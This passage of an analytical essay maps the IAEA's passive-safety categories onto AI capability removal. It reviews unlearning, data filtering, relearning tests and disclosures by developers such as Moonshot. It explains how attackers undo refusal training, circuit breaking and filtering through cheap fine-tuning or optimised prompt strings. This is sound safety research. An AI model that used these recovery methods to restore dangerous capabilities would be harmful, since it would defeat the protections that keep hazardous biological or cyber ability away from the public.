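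The deeper problem, which faster computers would not solve, is that the answer depends heavily on the assumed uncertainties. Thornsbury and colleagues report that including uncertainty about the model, the parameters and the surrounding conditions has in some cases changed reliability estimates by orders of magnitude. In the invented loop, with the same average capacity, reducing the standard deviation from 10 points to 5 cuts the probability of a shortfall by a factor of some 700, to about 0.003%. The probability rises to about 9% if the standard deviation is 15 points.

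Regulators usually accept these analyses as supplementary evidence in a wider safety case and look for robust margins more than an exact probability. Where nobody can quantify an uncertainty well, they want conservative assumptions.

Agreement on how to assess the reliability of passive safety systems has been slow. The IAEA's *Development of Methodologies for the Assessment of Passive Safety System Performance* describes a research project, planned for the agency's 2008–2009 budget cycle, that aimed to produce a single common method. The results were published in the IAEA's *Progress in Methodologies for the Assessment of Passive Safety System Reliability* (2014). More than a decade later, EPRI's researchers still found no consolidated approach that suited different reactor types and regulators. Their guidance combines existing methods. Experts first rank the physical phenomena that could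 affect a system, which also exposes gaps in knowledge. Analysts then combine the probability of functional failure with the probabilities of broken parts and human error. Thornsbury and colleagues tried this on a simplified system for cooling a containment building and describe the results as credible.

### The categories after 1991

The IAEA has kept the four categories but has done little with them. Its 2009 survey restates them and uses them to classify the main types of passive system. It puts six of seven ways to remove decay heat from the core in category D and the seventh, accumulators, in category C. The six include gravity tanks, core make-up tanks and several kinds of condenser and heat exchanger. These work in different ways and have different weaknesses, so the category is nearly useless to an engineer choosing among them.

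Systems that cool the containment building are more varied, and the survey often puts one type in two categories. In one design, water sprays onto the steel containment while air rises past it. The air flow is in category B, and the spray, which needs a signal, is in category D.

The survey later compares twenty reactor designs in tables that list each design's passive systems next to the physical phenomena that determine their performance, such as the effect of gas on condensation or the layering of hot and cold water in a tank. The tables omit the category letters. The IAEA concluded that systematic work on how well these phenomena were understood in passive systems was limited and "in general lacking".

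The survey also states that it does not recommend passive systems over active ones. But it quotes a more favorable view from an IAEA conference in 1991, the year the categories appeared. The conference called passive features a desirable way to make plants simpler and more reliable, to be used "wherever appropriate".

In its 2023 publication on terminology, the IAEA neither revises nor drops the categories. It mentions that the 1991 document suggests four, without listing them, and adds the term "passive design" for a reactor that relies entirely on passive systems to prevent and limit accidents. Safety terms were not the publication's main subject, so the brevity may not mean much. The IAEA's advice to speak of "passive safety features" only when giving specific examples does fit the history of the categories.

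At a workshop in Chicago in August 1989, E. Lo Prato and colleagues presented a paper that reviewed a draft of the scheme and made proposals of their own. The IAEA's consultants took the paper into account when they rewrote the text. The drafters conceded that the range from passive to active "may well have additional categories". Judging by the 2009 survey, category D would benefit most from a finer division.

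More categories would not supply the missing information about performance, though. Later difficulties in estimating reliability support the drafters' decision to avoid numerical criteria. A category is useful for recording what a feature depends on, as long as anyone relying on the feature also has separate evidence of how well it works.

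## Putting the scheme's questions to a trained model

The steps for sorting a reactor feature can also work for an AI model once someone has decided what counts as a hazard, an outside input and an emergency for it. No published work appears to have applied categories A to D to AI models, so these decisions have to be based on the wording of the 1991 document and on how people train, attack and test models.

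### Hazard and boundary

The IAEA lets a designer claim inherent safety only against a named hazard, and a claim of inability should also name one. For a model, the hazard is a capability, which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines as the ability to perform a particular type of task. "Virology" is too broad because, as *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out, vaccine developers need much of the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen. *Position* gives detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal as an example of something a model should not provide in any context.

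The claim that a model lacks a capability also needs a threshold. A model that scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options is doing no better than chance. A model that scores 40% has some relevant knowledge, but perhaps not enough to help anyone. A developer could set the limit at chance or at the point where a novice would gain real help, and the same model might pass under one limit and fail under the other. The IAEA could define its categories without numbers. An AI scheme could do the same, but it would still need a numerical limit for each hazardous capability, because capabilities come in degrees.

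The boundary is what the claim covers, which can be the weights alone, the weights with whatever prompt and tools a user might add, or the whole service with its filters and staff. An output filter is external if the boundary is the weights and internal if it is the service, much as the IAEA treats a battery as internal when it serves only one feature. A company that hosts its own model can reasonably draw the boundary around the whole service, but not once people can download the weights and run the model without the rest of the service.

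The IAEA's questions cover only what a safety feature needs to work. Assessors of a model also have to ask what must be kept away from it, because outsiders can add inputs through prompts and tools. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model might recover a dangerous capability within a single conversation by combining harmless facts and reasoning steps that its developers left intact.

### What a demand involves

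In reactor engineering, a demand is an event that requires a safety feature to work, such as a pipe break. For a designed inability, a demand is any attempt to get the capability out of the model, from asking a plain question to deliberately altering the weights.

An adversary's options depend on their access to the model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use three classes of adversary from computer security. A black-box adversary can only send prompts and read the answers. A gray-box adversary also knows something about the model, such as its architecture or which unlearning procedure its developer applied. A white-box adversary has the weights and can inspect and change anything inside the network. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access.

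For a trained model, the IAEA's three requirements (a signal, a motive force and the means to continue) become questions about what must detect the demand, what must act on it, and what must keep acting for the inability to hold. The answers differ considerably between the usual methods.

| Method | What must detect the demand | What must act | What must keep acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A separate program that reads the answer | The program that blocks or rewrites the answer | The filter, on every later answer |
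| Refusal training | The network, as it processes the request | The network, by producing a refusal | The learned refusal, through the whole conversation and any later training |
| Unlearning that hides knowledge | The network, as it processes the request | Changed weights that disrupt the processing | The same changes, through any later training |
| Filtering data before pretraining | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone supplies the missing material |

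Losing power matters less for a model than for a reactor, because a model without electricity cannot answer questions and is therefore harmless. It matters only for protective parts that can fail while the model keeps running. If a filter crashes, the service can either stop answering or continue unfiltered. For that failure, the service is fail-safe in the IAEA's sense only if it stops answering.

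Refusal training is the closest equivalent to a check valve, because the request itself triggers the refusal without any outside signal. But users can reword a request, whereas the pressure that a check valve responds to can't be disguised. For example, users can present a harmful request as a question for a class, and Siddiqui and colleagues report that attackers have exploited this widely.

Unlearning is harder to place, because the question about detection can bear on whether a method removes knowledge at all. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disturbs the values that the network computes in some of its layers when the prompt is harmful and preserves them when the prompt is harmless. Such a network has two states, so something in its weights must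 distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If the knowledge were gone, the network would not need to switch. This suggests that RMU leaves the knowledge in place but doesn't prove it, since the same training might also destroy some knowledge.

The answers can also depend on how a developer uses a method. Roland and colleagues propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which add a small module to the network for each sensitive field and steer most of what the network learns about a field, such as virology, into that field's module. A company that hosts the model could switch the virology module on for approved laboratories and off for everyone else, but something outside the network would have to identify the user and set the switch. If the company instead deletes the module before publishing the weights, nothing has to be detected or switched. The training is the same in both cases, just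 as a cooling loop can have the same tubes and pool with or without a valve.

### Where the reactor terms do not fit

The IAEA's two-state rule does not fit a capability the model never learned, because the network is in the same condition whether a user asks about viruses or cooking. This kind of inability resembles a containment wall, which is exempt from the rule because it is a structure.

The resemblance is close for triggers, but it is little help in judging strength. An engineer can measure a wall and calculate the pressure it will withstand, but missing knowledge has no comparable dimension to measure, so a developer has to find another way to estimate how much effort would overcome it.

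The questions about working fluids and moving parts fit a trained model less well. One could compare the values flowing through a network to a working fluid, but they flow for every word the model produces, even when it lacks the capability in question, so no inability would count as motionless. GRAM's switch is a little like a moving part, and Roland and colleagues found that they could set it anywhere between off and on, like a valve. But it is a number in a program, so it cannot corrode or stick.

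Motion may lower a reactor feature's category because moving parts wear out and need testing. If so, a distinction based on motion has no basis in software, and categories B and C probably mean nothing for a model. We can still ask whether an inability depends on a trigger, and whether that trigger is inside or outside the boundary.

The worst mismatch is in the source of the demand on the safety system. Attackers look for the system's weakest point, whereas pipes break without regard to it. Developers sometimes train a model against simulated attacks, but Siddiqui and colleagues caution that the protection is only as good as the simulated attacker and may fail when a real attack differs in minor settings.

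An attacker with the weights can also alter the safety feature itself. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that implement the refusal or unlearning, as if a pipe break could also alter the check valve meant to respond to it. Knowing that a feature works without outside help is therefore of limited use without knowing how hard the feature is to undo.

### Self-containment and recovery cost

Grading a designed inability therefore requires two measures. Self-containment is the degree to which the inability holds without signals, power or forces from outside the boundary. Recovery effort is the data, computing and skill that someone needs to restore a missing capability, or to create it if the model never had it.

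Ranking safeguards by how self-contained they are can give a different order from ranking them by how hard they are to defeat. Refusal training is self-contained because everything it needs is in the weights, but a little fine-tuning may undo it. An output filter depends on a program outside the weights, though it could be hard to evade if the company guards the weights well and watches for suspicious accounts. A developer could therefore make either method look good by reporting only one of the two measures.

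A model's ordinary behaviour does not show how much data and computing it would take to recover a missing capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability, where fine-tuning brings out something the model already has, from teaching it, where the training data must supply the structure the model lacks. Two models may fail a test equally badly before fine-tuning, even though one needs only eliciting and the other needs teaching. Eliciting may take so little data and computing that people with few resources can do it.

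The three requirements for recovering an ability can't easily be traded for one another. An unpublished laboratory protocol may be impossible to get at any price, though published virology papers are easy to collect. Someone with plenty of data may lack the hardware to fine-tune a very large model. A single figure for the difficulty of recovery usually describes one requirement and holds the other two fixed.

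Siddiqui and colleagues accept that removing dangerous knowledge perfectly is difficult, but argue that making it harder to recover still stops the great majority of realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. That seems right, provided the developer says which attackers it would stop. They are replying to people who doubt this is worth doing, on the grounds that knowledge in a large model is so spread out and interconnected that nobody can remove a dangerous part without damaging the rest.

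### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger give removal an exact definition. They take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed this fact if the finished weights would not be predictably different had the other year been the right answer. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Testers cannot easily calculate this for a large network, so they try to bring the knowledge back and see what happens.

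A relearning test fine-tunes a model on a fixed amount of relevant data and measures how much of the missing capability returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard terms. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Unlearning turns the base model into an unlearned model, which the test then fine-tunes into a relearned model. The control is a retain model, trained from scratch on only the retain set.

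Roland and colleagues fine-tune each of their larger models on 512 sequences of text from the missing field, about half a million tokens (word fragments). That is a little over 1% of the roughly 40 million tokens their 800-million-parameter reference model was trained on in each sensitive field. They use the same amount for every model and method, and record the best result each model reaches during fine-tuning.

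Testing with a fixed budget of data and computing makes methods comparable, but it shows only how much capability that budget recovers. To estimate the budget needed to reach a given level of capability, a tester would have to repeat the test with larger budgets until the model got there. Roland and colleagues state that their budget represents a limited adversary, and that with substantially more data or computing one should expect partial recovery even from models that never saw the material.

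Suppose a model regains a capability after 200 steps of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger point out that the step count means little without a baseline, because the fine-tuning may have either uncovered hidden knowledge or taught it again.

Feng and colleagues used a small language model, Phi-1.5, and questions about 200 fictitious authors to demonstrate the problem. The model predates the material about these authors, so it could not have learned about them. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, then tested it on questions about different people. Its accuracy still rose significantly. They attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions that let the model answer better without knowing the facts. Without a control, a tester who saw the same gain in an unlearned model would have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

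Prompts can also introduce information unnoticed. One attack searches for a 100-token string that draws out supposedly forgotten answers when placed before a question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, since each token is one of some 32,000. Recording the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

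To see whether this could happen in practice, they trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had more or less memorised a set of biology questions. They optimised a string on this copy, then added it before the same questions when testing the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Part of the gain might come from handling multiple-choice questions better. Nobody had applied an unlearning method to the original model, so the gain did not come from hidden knowledge that such a method had failed to remove.

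Deeb and Roger's solution is to fine-tune on some facts and test on others. They divide the facts that a model should have forgotten into a training set T and a test set V, chosen so that knowing T does not help anyone guess V. In their experiments, T contained 628 facts and V 157. If fine-tuning on T also brings back V, the answers to V must have been in the weights. They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

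recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

This rate can be misleading because it does not subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scores 75% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 25%, the recovery rate is 33%, even though the unlearned model is only guessing.

The split also works better for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger cut skill-based questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge because learning to answer one could help a model answer another. But much of what makes a person or a model dangerous in a laboratory is skill. Since practice on one task helps with the next, there is no good substitute for a control model when testing skills.

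Controls are easy to find only among small models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a matched family of models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The baseline was trained on 550 billion unfiltered tokens. The researchers also trained a strongly filtered counterpart, removing 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from the final phase. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) likewise uses data-filtered models as its "gold standard". Shankar and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to retrain a modern large model just for comparison. Developers of the largest models will therefore usually have to argue from smaller ones.

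If the tested model recovers more than the control, some of the knowledge was probably still there. If both recover equally, the result is consistent with removal. Occasionally the tested model recovers less. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, this happened with every unlearned model of handwritten digits. Such a model cannot retain less knowledge of the forgotten digit than a model never trained on it, so the unlearning must have made relearning harder in some way other than removing knowledge. This added difficulty is not evidence of removal, and an attacker may find a form of fine-tuning that avoids it.

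Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions for both. A test that fine-tunes on a different format could therefore overstate how many examples relearning requires.

### The compute ratio

Accuracy on a set of questions is one way to score a relearning test. Roland and colleagues use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so lower is better. Loss is awkward to compare directly because each further reduction takes more training than the last. They convert it into a share of a reference model's training, which they call the compute ratio:

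CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) ÷ L⁻¹(ℓ(R, D))

Here M is the tested model, D is a set of texts from one field, and R is a reference model of standard design trained on everything, including that field. ℓ is the loss of a finished model on D. L is the reference model's learning curve, which gives its loss after any number of training steps, and L⁻¹ gives the step at which the reference model reached a given loss.

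To obtain the curve, the researchers measure the reference model's loss about 100 times during training and fit a formula:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants that they estimate separately for each field.

In an invented example, a reference model trains for 100,000 steps, with A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. Its loss on virology papers is 3.71 at step 20,000, 3.57 at step 30,000 and 3.16 at the end. A tested model with a loss of 3.71 matches the reference at step 20,000, so its compute ratio is 20,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.2. If fine-tuning lowers its loss to 3.57, the ratio rises to 0.3. That drop of about 0.15 corresponds to 10,000 steps of the reference's training, and the next drop of the same size would correspond to nearly 16,000.

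Whether a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is worrying depends on the control, a model that was never trained on virology papers. If the control also goes from 0.2 to 0.3, the test gives no sign of hidden knowledge. If the control stops at 0.3 and the tested model reaches 0.9, most of the capability was probably still in the tested model's weights.

An inability does not have to score zero, and in practice it will not, because a model learns grammar and general science from other texts, and both help it predict virology papers. Roland and colleagues report a ratio of 0.65 for one model on a category of children's stories left out of its training. A score of 0.2 therefore does not mean the model has a fifth of the dangerous knowledge.

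The ratio also depends on the reference model, which must be the same size as the tested model in these experiments. A score of 0.2 against a very large reference could represent more ability than a score of 1 against a tiny one. Because loss is averaged over a lot of text, a model with a low ratio could still contain the few facts that matter most. Roland and colleagues concede that loss may not give a complete picture. The compute ratio is useful for comparing methods on equal terms, but a developer who claims that a model is below a dangerous level of ability still needs to test it on the dangerous task.

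### Two existing classifications

AI researchers already have ways to sort these methods. Shankar and colleagues use three levels, defined by how deeply the knowledge has gone:

- **Behavioural suppression.** The model does not produce the unwanted material under ordinary prompting, but the knowledge may still be in its weights.
- **Representation-level attenuation.** The knowledge is weaker inside the network, though partial recovery may be possible.
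- **True forgetting.** The model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data, both in its answers and internally.

They match each level to the attackers it withstands. Suppression holds against black-box users who make little effort, attenuation makes attacks harder for gray-box attackers, and only true forgetting offers any robustness when the attacker has the weights. The level a developer needs depends on the threat. Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from reproducing copyrighted text, but true forgetting is needed for hazardous knowledge, and none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it.

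Siddiqui and colleagues sort interventions by the stage at which the developer makes them. The data layer covers the choice of training material, the learning layer covers changes to the weights or to the network's internal processing, and the system layer covers filters, monitors and tool limits placed around the finished model.

The two schemes divide the same methods differently. Refusal training and an output filter would both count as behavioural suppression on Shankar and colleagues' scale, but refusal training belongs to the learning layer and the filter to the system layer. Refusal training and a perfect unlearning method would share the learning layer but sit at opposite ends of the scale. A developer knows a method's layer before testing anything, but has to test the resulting model to determine its level on the scale. For true forgetting, that test requires the comparison with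 a retrained model, which is infeasible for large systems.

The layers come closer to showing whether a protection is self-contained, since anything in the system layer lies outside the weights. They do not settle the question, because the learning layer includes techniques that steer a network's internal values while it runs without changing its weights. Someone who downloads only the weights would not get the protection these techniques provide.

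The levels come closer to measuring the effort needed to recover an ability, but they record only what access an attacker needs. The claim made for the top level is also too strong. Shankar and colleagues describe true forgetting as a defence against every class of attacker, arguing that no knowledge remains to be recovered. But an attacker with the weights can teach the model from new data. Even if a model meets their strictest definition, this may take little effort when the missing material is short and easy to find.

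## Capabilities that were never learned

To find out how hard it is to teach a model a capability it never learned, researchers can train one without the relevant material and then attack it. A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this in *Deep Ignorance*.

### From a word list to a trained model

The team wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but little that might help someone build a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on topics that border on weapons work. They then built a blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents that accompany the questions.

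A program then searched the training data for the listed terms. About 92% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining contained too few of them to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A word search needs little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of documents, but it cannot distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a newspaper article about the flu season. The pipeline therefore has a second stage, a classifier that estimates how likely each flagged document is to be unsafe. The researchers built the classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on 198,184 labelled documents. They discarded the flagged documents that scored above a threshold.

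Because the classifier processed only the flagged documents, running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train a model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers' strong filter did not use the classifier. It discarded every flagged document, including a lot of harmless science. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase of pretraining, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

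They then trained each model from scratch. The filtered datasets were smaller, so they repeated some documents to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. Training from scratch is the method's main inconvenience, because a developer who later finds that the filter missed something has to train again or fall back on unlearning.

### Attacks on the filtered models

The original WMDP-Bio was a poor test because a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a completion-style test of 1,076 questions. It compares the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options together.

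On the completion-style test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The researchers used circuit breaking as a comparison because earlier work had found it the best available protection against tampering. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking noticeably harmed general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

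The methods differed much more under attack. In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on two passes through the document collection from which they had drawn the blocklist, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. They resisted the attack more than ten times as long as the models protected only by circuit breaking.

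The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles instead of biology. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A user could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, using only harmless data.

Filtering gave little protection when the answer was in the prompt. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, much like the unfiltered one, because they could still read about a subject they had never learned. Circuit breaking did help, since it impaired the model's ability to use such material even when the prompt contained the answer.

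The two methods therefore complement each other. Models with both were better than models with filtering alone at resisting example questions in the prompt and direct manipulation of their internal values. But no model, even with both protections, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions, much as Feng and colleagues found with their fictitious authors.

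Filtering also seems to suit some hazards better than others. Other groups that filtered toxic text out of training data sometimes ended up with models that were easier to talk into harmful behaviour. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as virology, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge.

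### What the attack cost

The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. That is very little compute, and the experiment cannot establish resistance to larger attacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take the 17 hours to cover all four of the team's fine-tuning runs. On that reading, a single run that adjusted every weight needed close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the attack did not bring the filtered model level with the unfiltered one, but the difference offers little reassurance.

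*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run several thousand more, so the number of steps is a weak barrier. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless. Truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

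These results are also limited evidence about larger models. The team stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio questions, and did not train them to follow instructions. The models were weaker than other open models of their size. A current frontier model can learn more from a given text and reason further from the information it has.

### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, from matching names on a list to giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model written instructions for assessing each document. Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial test documents but far too expensive to run on a whole training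 corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was nearly as accurate.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not drop significantly.

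The filtered model kept two-thirds of the lead, so it still had some of the knowledge in question. But the unfiltered model did not know much either, so a filter could show only a small effect. Chen and colleagues left open how well their models would resist fine-tuning.

The researchers had Sonnet check the documents that the small classifier flagged, expecting this to make the filter more precise. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Sonnet had excelled. A filter's accuracy on test documents is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on the filtered data lacks the capability.

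### Filtering by the word

Filtering training data by document is rather coarse. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, some of which included short French phrases, and the model picked up basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they filter single tokens. An otherwise harmless article may contain a dangerous sentence, and a document-level filter has to keep or remove the whole article.

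The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the capability to prevent and biology as the neighbouring field to preserve. A classifier marked each medical token in the training text. In one version, called loss masking, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but training never adjusted its weights to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced each marked token, so the original token was never in the model's input.

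Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Their largest model with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had used about a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. These figures correspond loosely to compute ratios of 0.0001 and 0.03. They are not comparable with the ratios Roland and colleagues report, because Rathi and Radford compared each model with a series of finished models of different sizes and scored it only on medical tokens, leaving out the ordinary words that any model can predict.

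On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. On common health questions, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers correct at most about a tenth as often as the baseline's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The fine-tuning results are less impressive than the 7,000-fold slowdown. When fine-tuned on medical papers, a 1.8-billion-parameter model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as one treated with the unlearning method RMU. The ratio was three for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering.

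That last figure is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded everything suspicious, whereas Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance missed documents against false alarms. They also measured the effort needed to catch up completely, and medicine is a far larger subject than the narrow slice of biology in WMDP-Bio. Until someone runs both tests on the same models, the claim that filtering is ten times as robust applies only to particular filters.

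Token filtering unexpectedly made it easier to train the models later to refuse medical questions. The models with blanked-out tokens refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Document-filtered models had trouble distinguishing the two and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model only has to detect words it never trained on. A developer could therefore train a model to refuse questions about a subject it never learned, though fine-tuning could remove that refusal as easily as any other.

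### Models of proteins and genomes

Specialised biological models learn from protein or gene sequences rather than from general text. They are usually small and their developers usually publish the weights, so filtering the training data is one of the few protections that can remain in place when others download the model. Evo 2, an open model of genomes, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. According to Maiwald and colleagues, earlier researchers fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of the capabilities that the developers had hoped to prevent. But there is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so nobody could measure how much ability the filter had removed or what share of it the fine-tuning had restored.

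Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison for protein models by training versions of the open model ESM-2, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The widest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. In the larger models, filtering clearly weakened predictions about viral proteins, such as the effect of a mutation, but barely affected predictions about other proteins.

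The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the data they had filtered out. This restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive model to restore, with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models took more computing to restore, and the researchers think the cost might become an obstacle for models much larger than these. Even permitted data helped an attacker a little, because further training on measurements of non-viral proteins closed part of the gap.

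These protein models failed completely under attack, while the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted, but the difference may be mostly due to the size of the attacks. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the 305-million-token attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Maiwald and colleagues needed slightly more, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, to restore their largest protein model. The subjects and models are too different for a firm conclusion, but the comparison gives no reason to expect language models to resist an attack ten times as large.

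Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. They suggest controlling access to such data or to the models. They also found that filtering out some viral families mostly affected predictions about those families, so an attacker would need the specific missing data and could not substitute something similar. How securely a capability stays missing from this kind of model therefore depends largely on how well other people guard the data.

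*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases. It also reports that filtered models may already contain useful signals about viruses, which a simple statistical model can extract from the network's internal values. If that is right, filtered models still learn some of what the filter seems to have prevented, because proteins in general have enough in common with viral ones.

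None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark connects better predictions about viral proteins to actual biological risk.

### What developers disclose

Filtering is now common, but developers describe it in little detail. *Deep Ignorance* names several, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, that had mentioned filtering harmful content by mid-2025. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for publishing weights. A sentence or two in a model's documentation is weak support for that decision.

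The Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed more in October 2026, when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The News International) reports that the text was removed from the data for mid-training, which comes after the main phase of pretraining. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

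The company also published results from its internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on which K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar control version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company had verified these results. If they are accurate, the model fails about twice as often as it otherwise would, but it still succeeds four times out of five and beat its predecessor. The capability is reduced, so it would be wrong to classify it as absent just because the developer used filtering.

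Tencent, a much larger Chinese company, made a stronger claim. According to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a brief Swedish news item based on the *South China Morning Post*, Tencent removed the ability to hack from its open model Hy4 and kept the ability to defend against hackers. Such a clean split would be surprising, because defenders also have to find vulnerabilities. The claim would need a published test of both abilities, before and after fine-tuning, to be credible.

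A developer could make a useful disclosure without revealing the blocklist by stating the hazard, the share of documents removed, the stages of training at which the filter applied, the score of an unfiltered control, and the data and computing that testers used in trying to restore the capability. Moonshot has disclosed parts of this. The academic experiments provide nearly all of it, but for models that few people would want to use.

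### Whether absence is inherent safety

The absence of a capability can seem like inherent safety, which the IAEA defines partly by the choice of material. Training data are roughly the closest equivalent in software. A plant with no combustible materials cannot catch fire, and a model trained on no text about dangerous viruses would seem unable to explain them.

A filter probably does not eliminate the hazard. With filtering, the Anthropic model kept most of its small lead over guessing, and no filter catches every document. But suppose a filter did catch every document, and the model could not work out the missing knowledge from what remained.

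The claim would still fail, because the 1991 text rules out any change of configuration that leads to an unsafe state. Fine-tuning is such a change, and it restored nearly all the capability the protein models had lost. The definition contains no numerical limit, so the claim would fail whether restoring the capability cost $80 or $80 million.

A defender of the claim can reply that a retrained model is a different model, and that a plant without combustible materials meets the definition even though someone could rebuild it out of wood. On this view, the original weights never become capable, and the attacker is responsible for the new weights that retraining produces.

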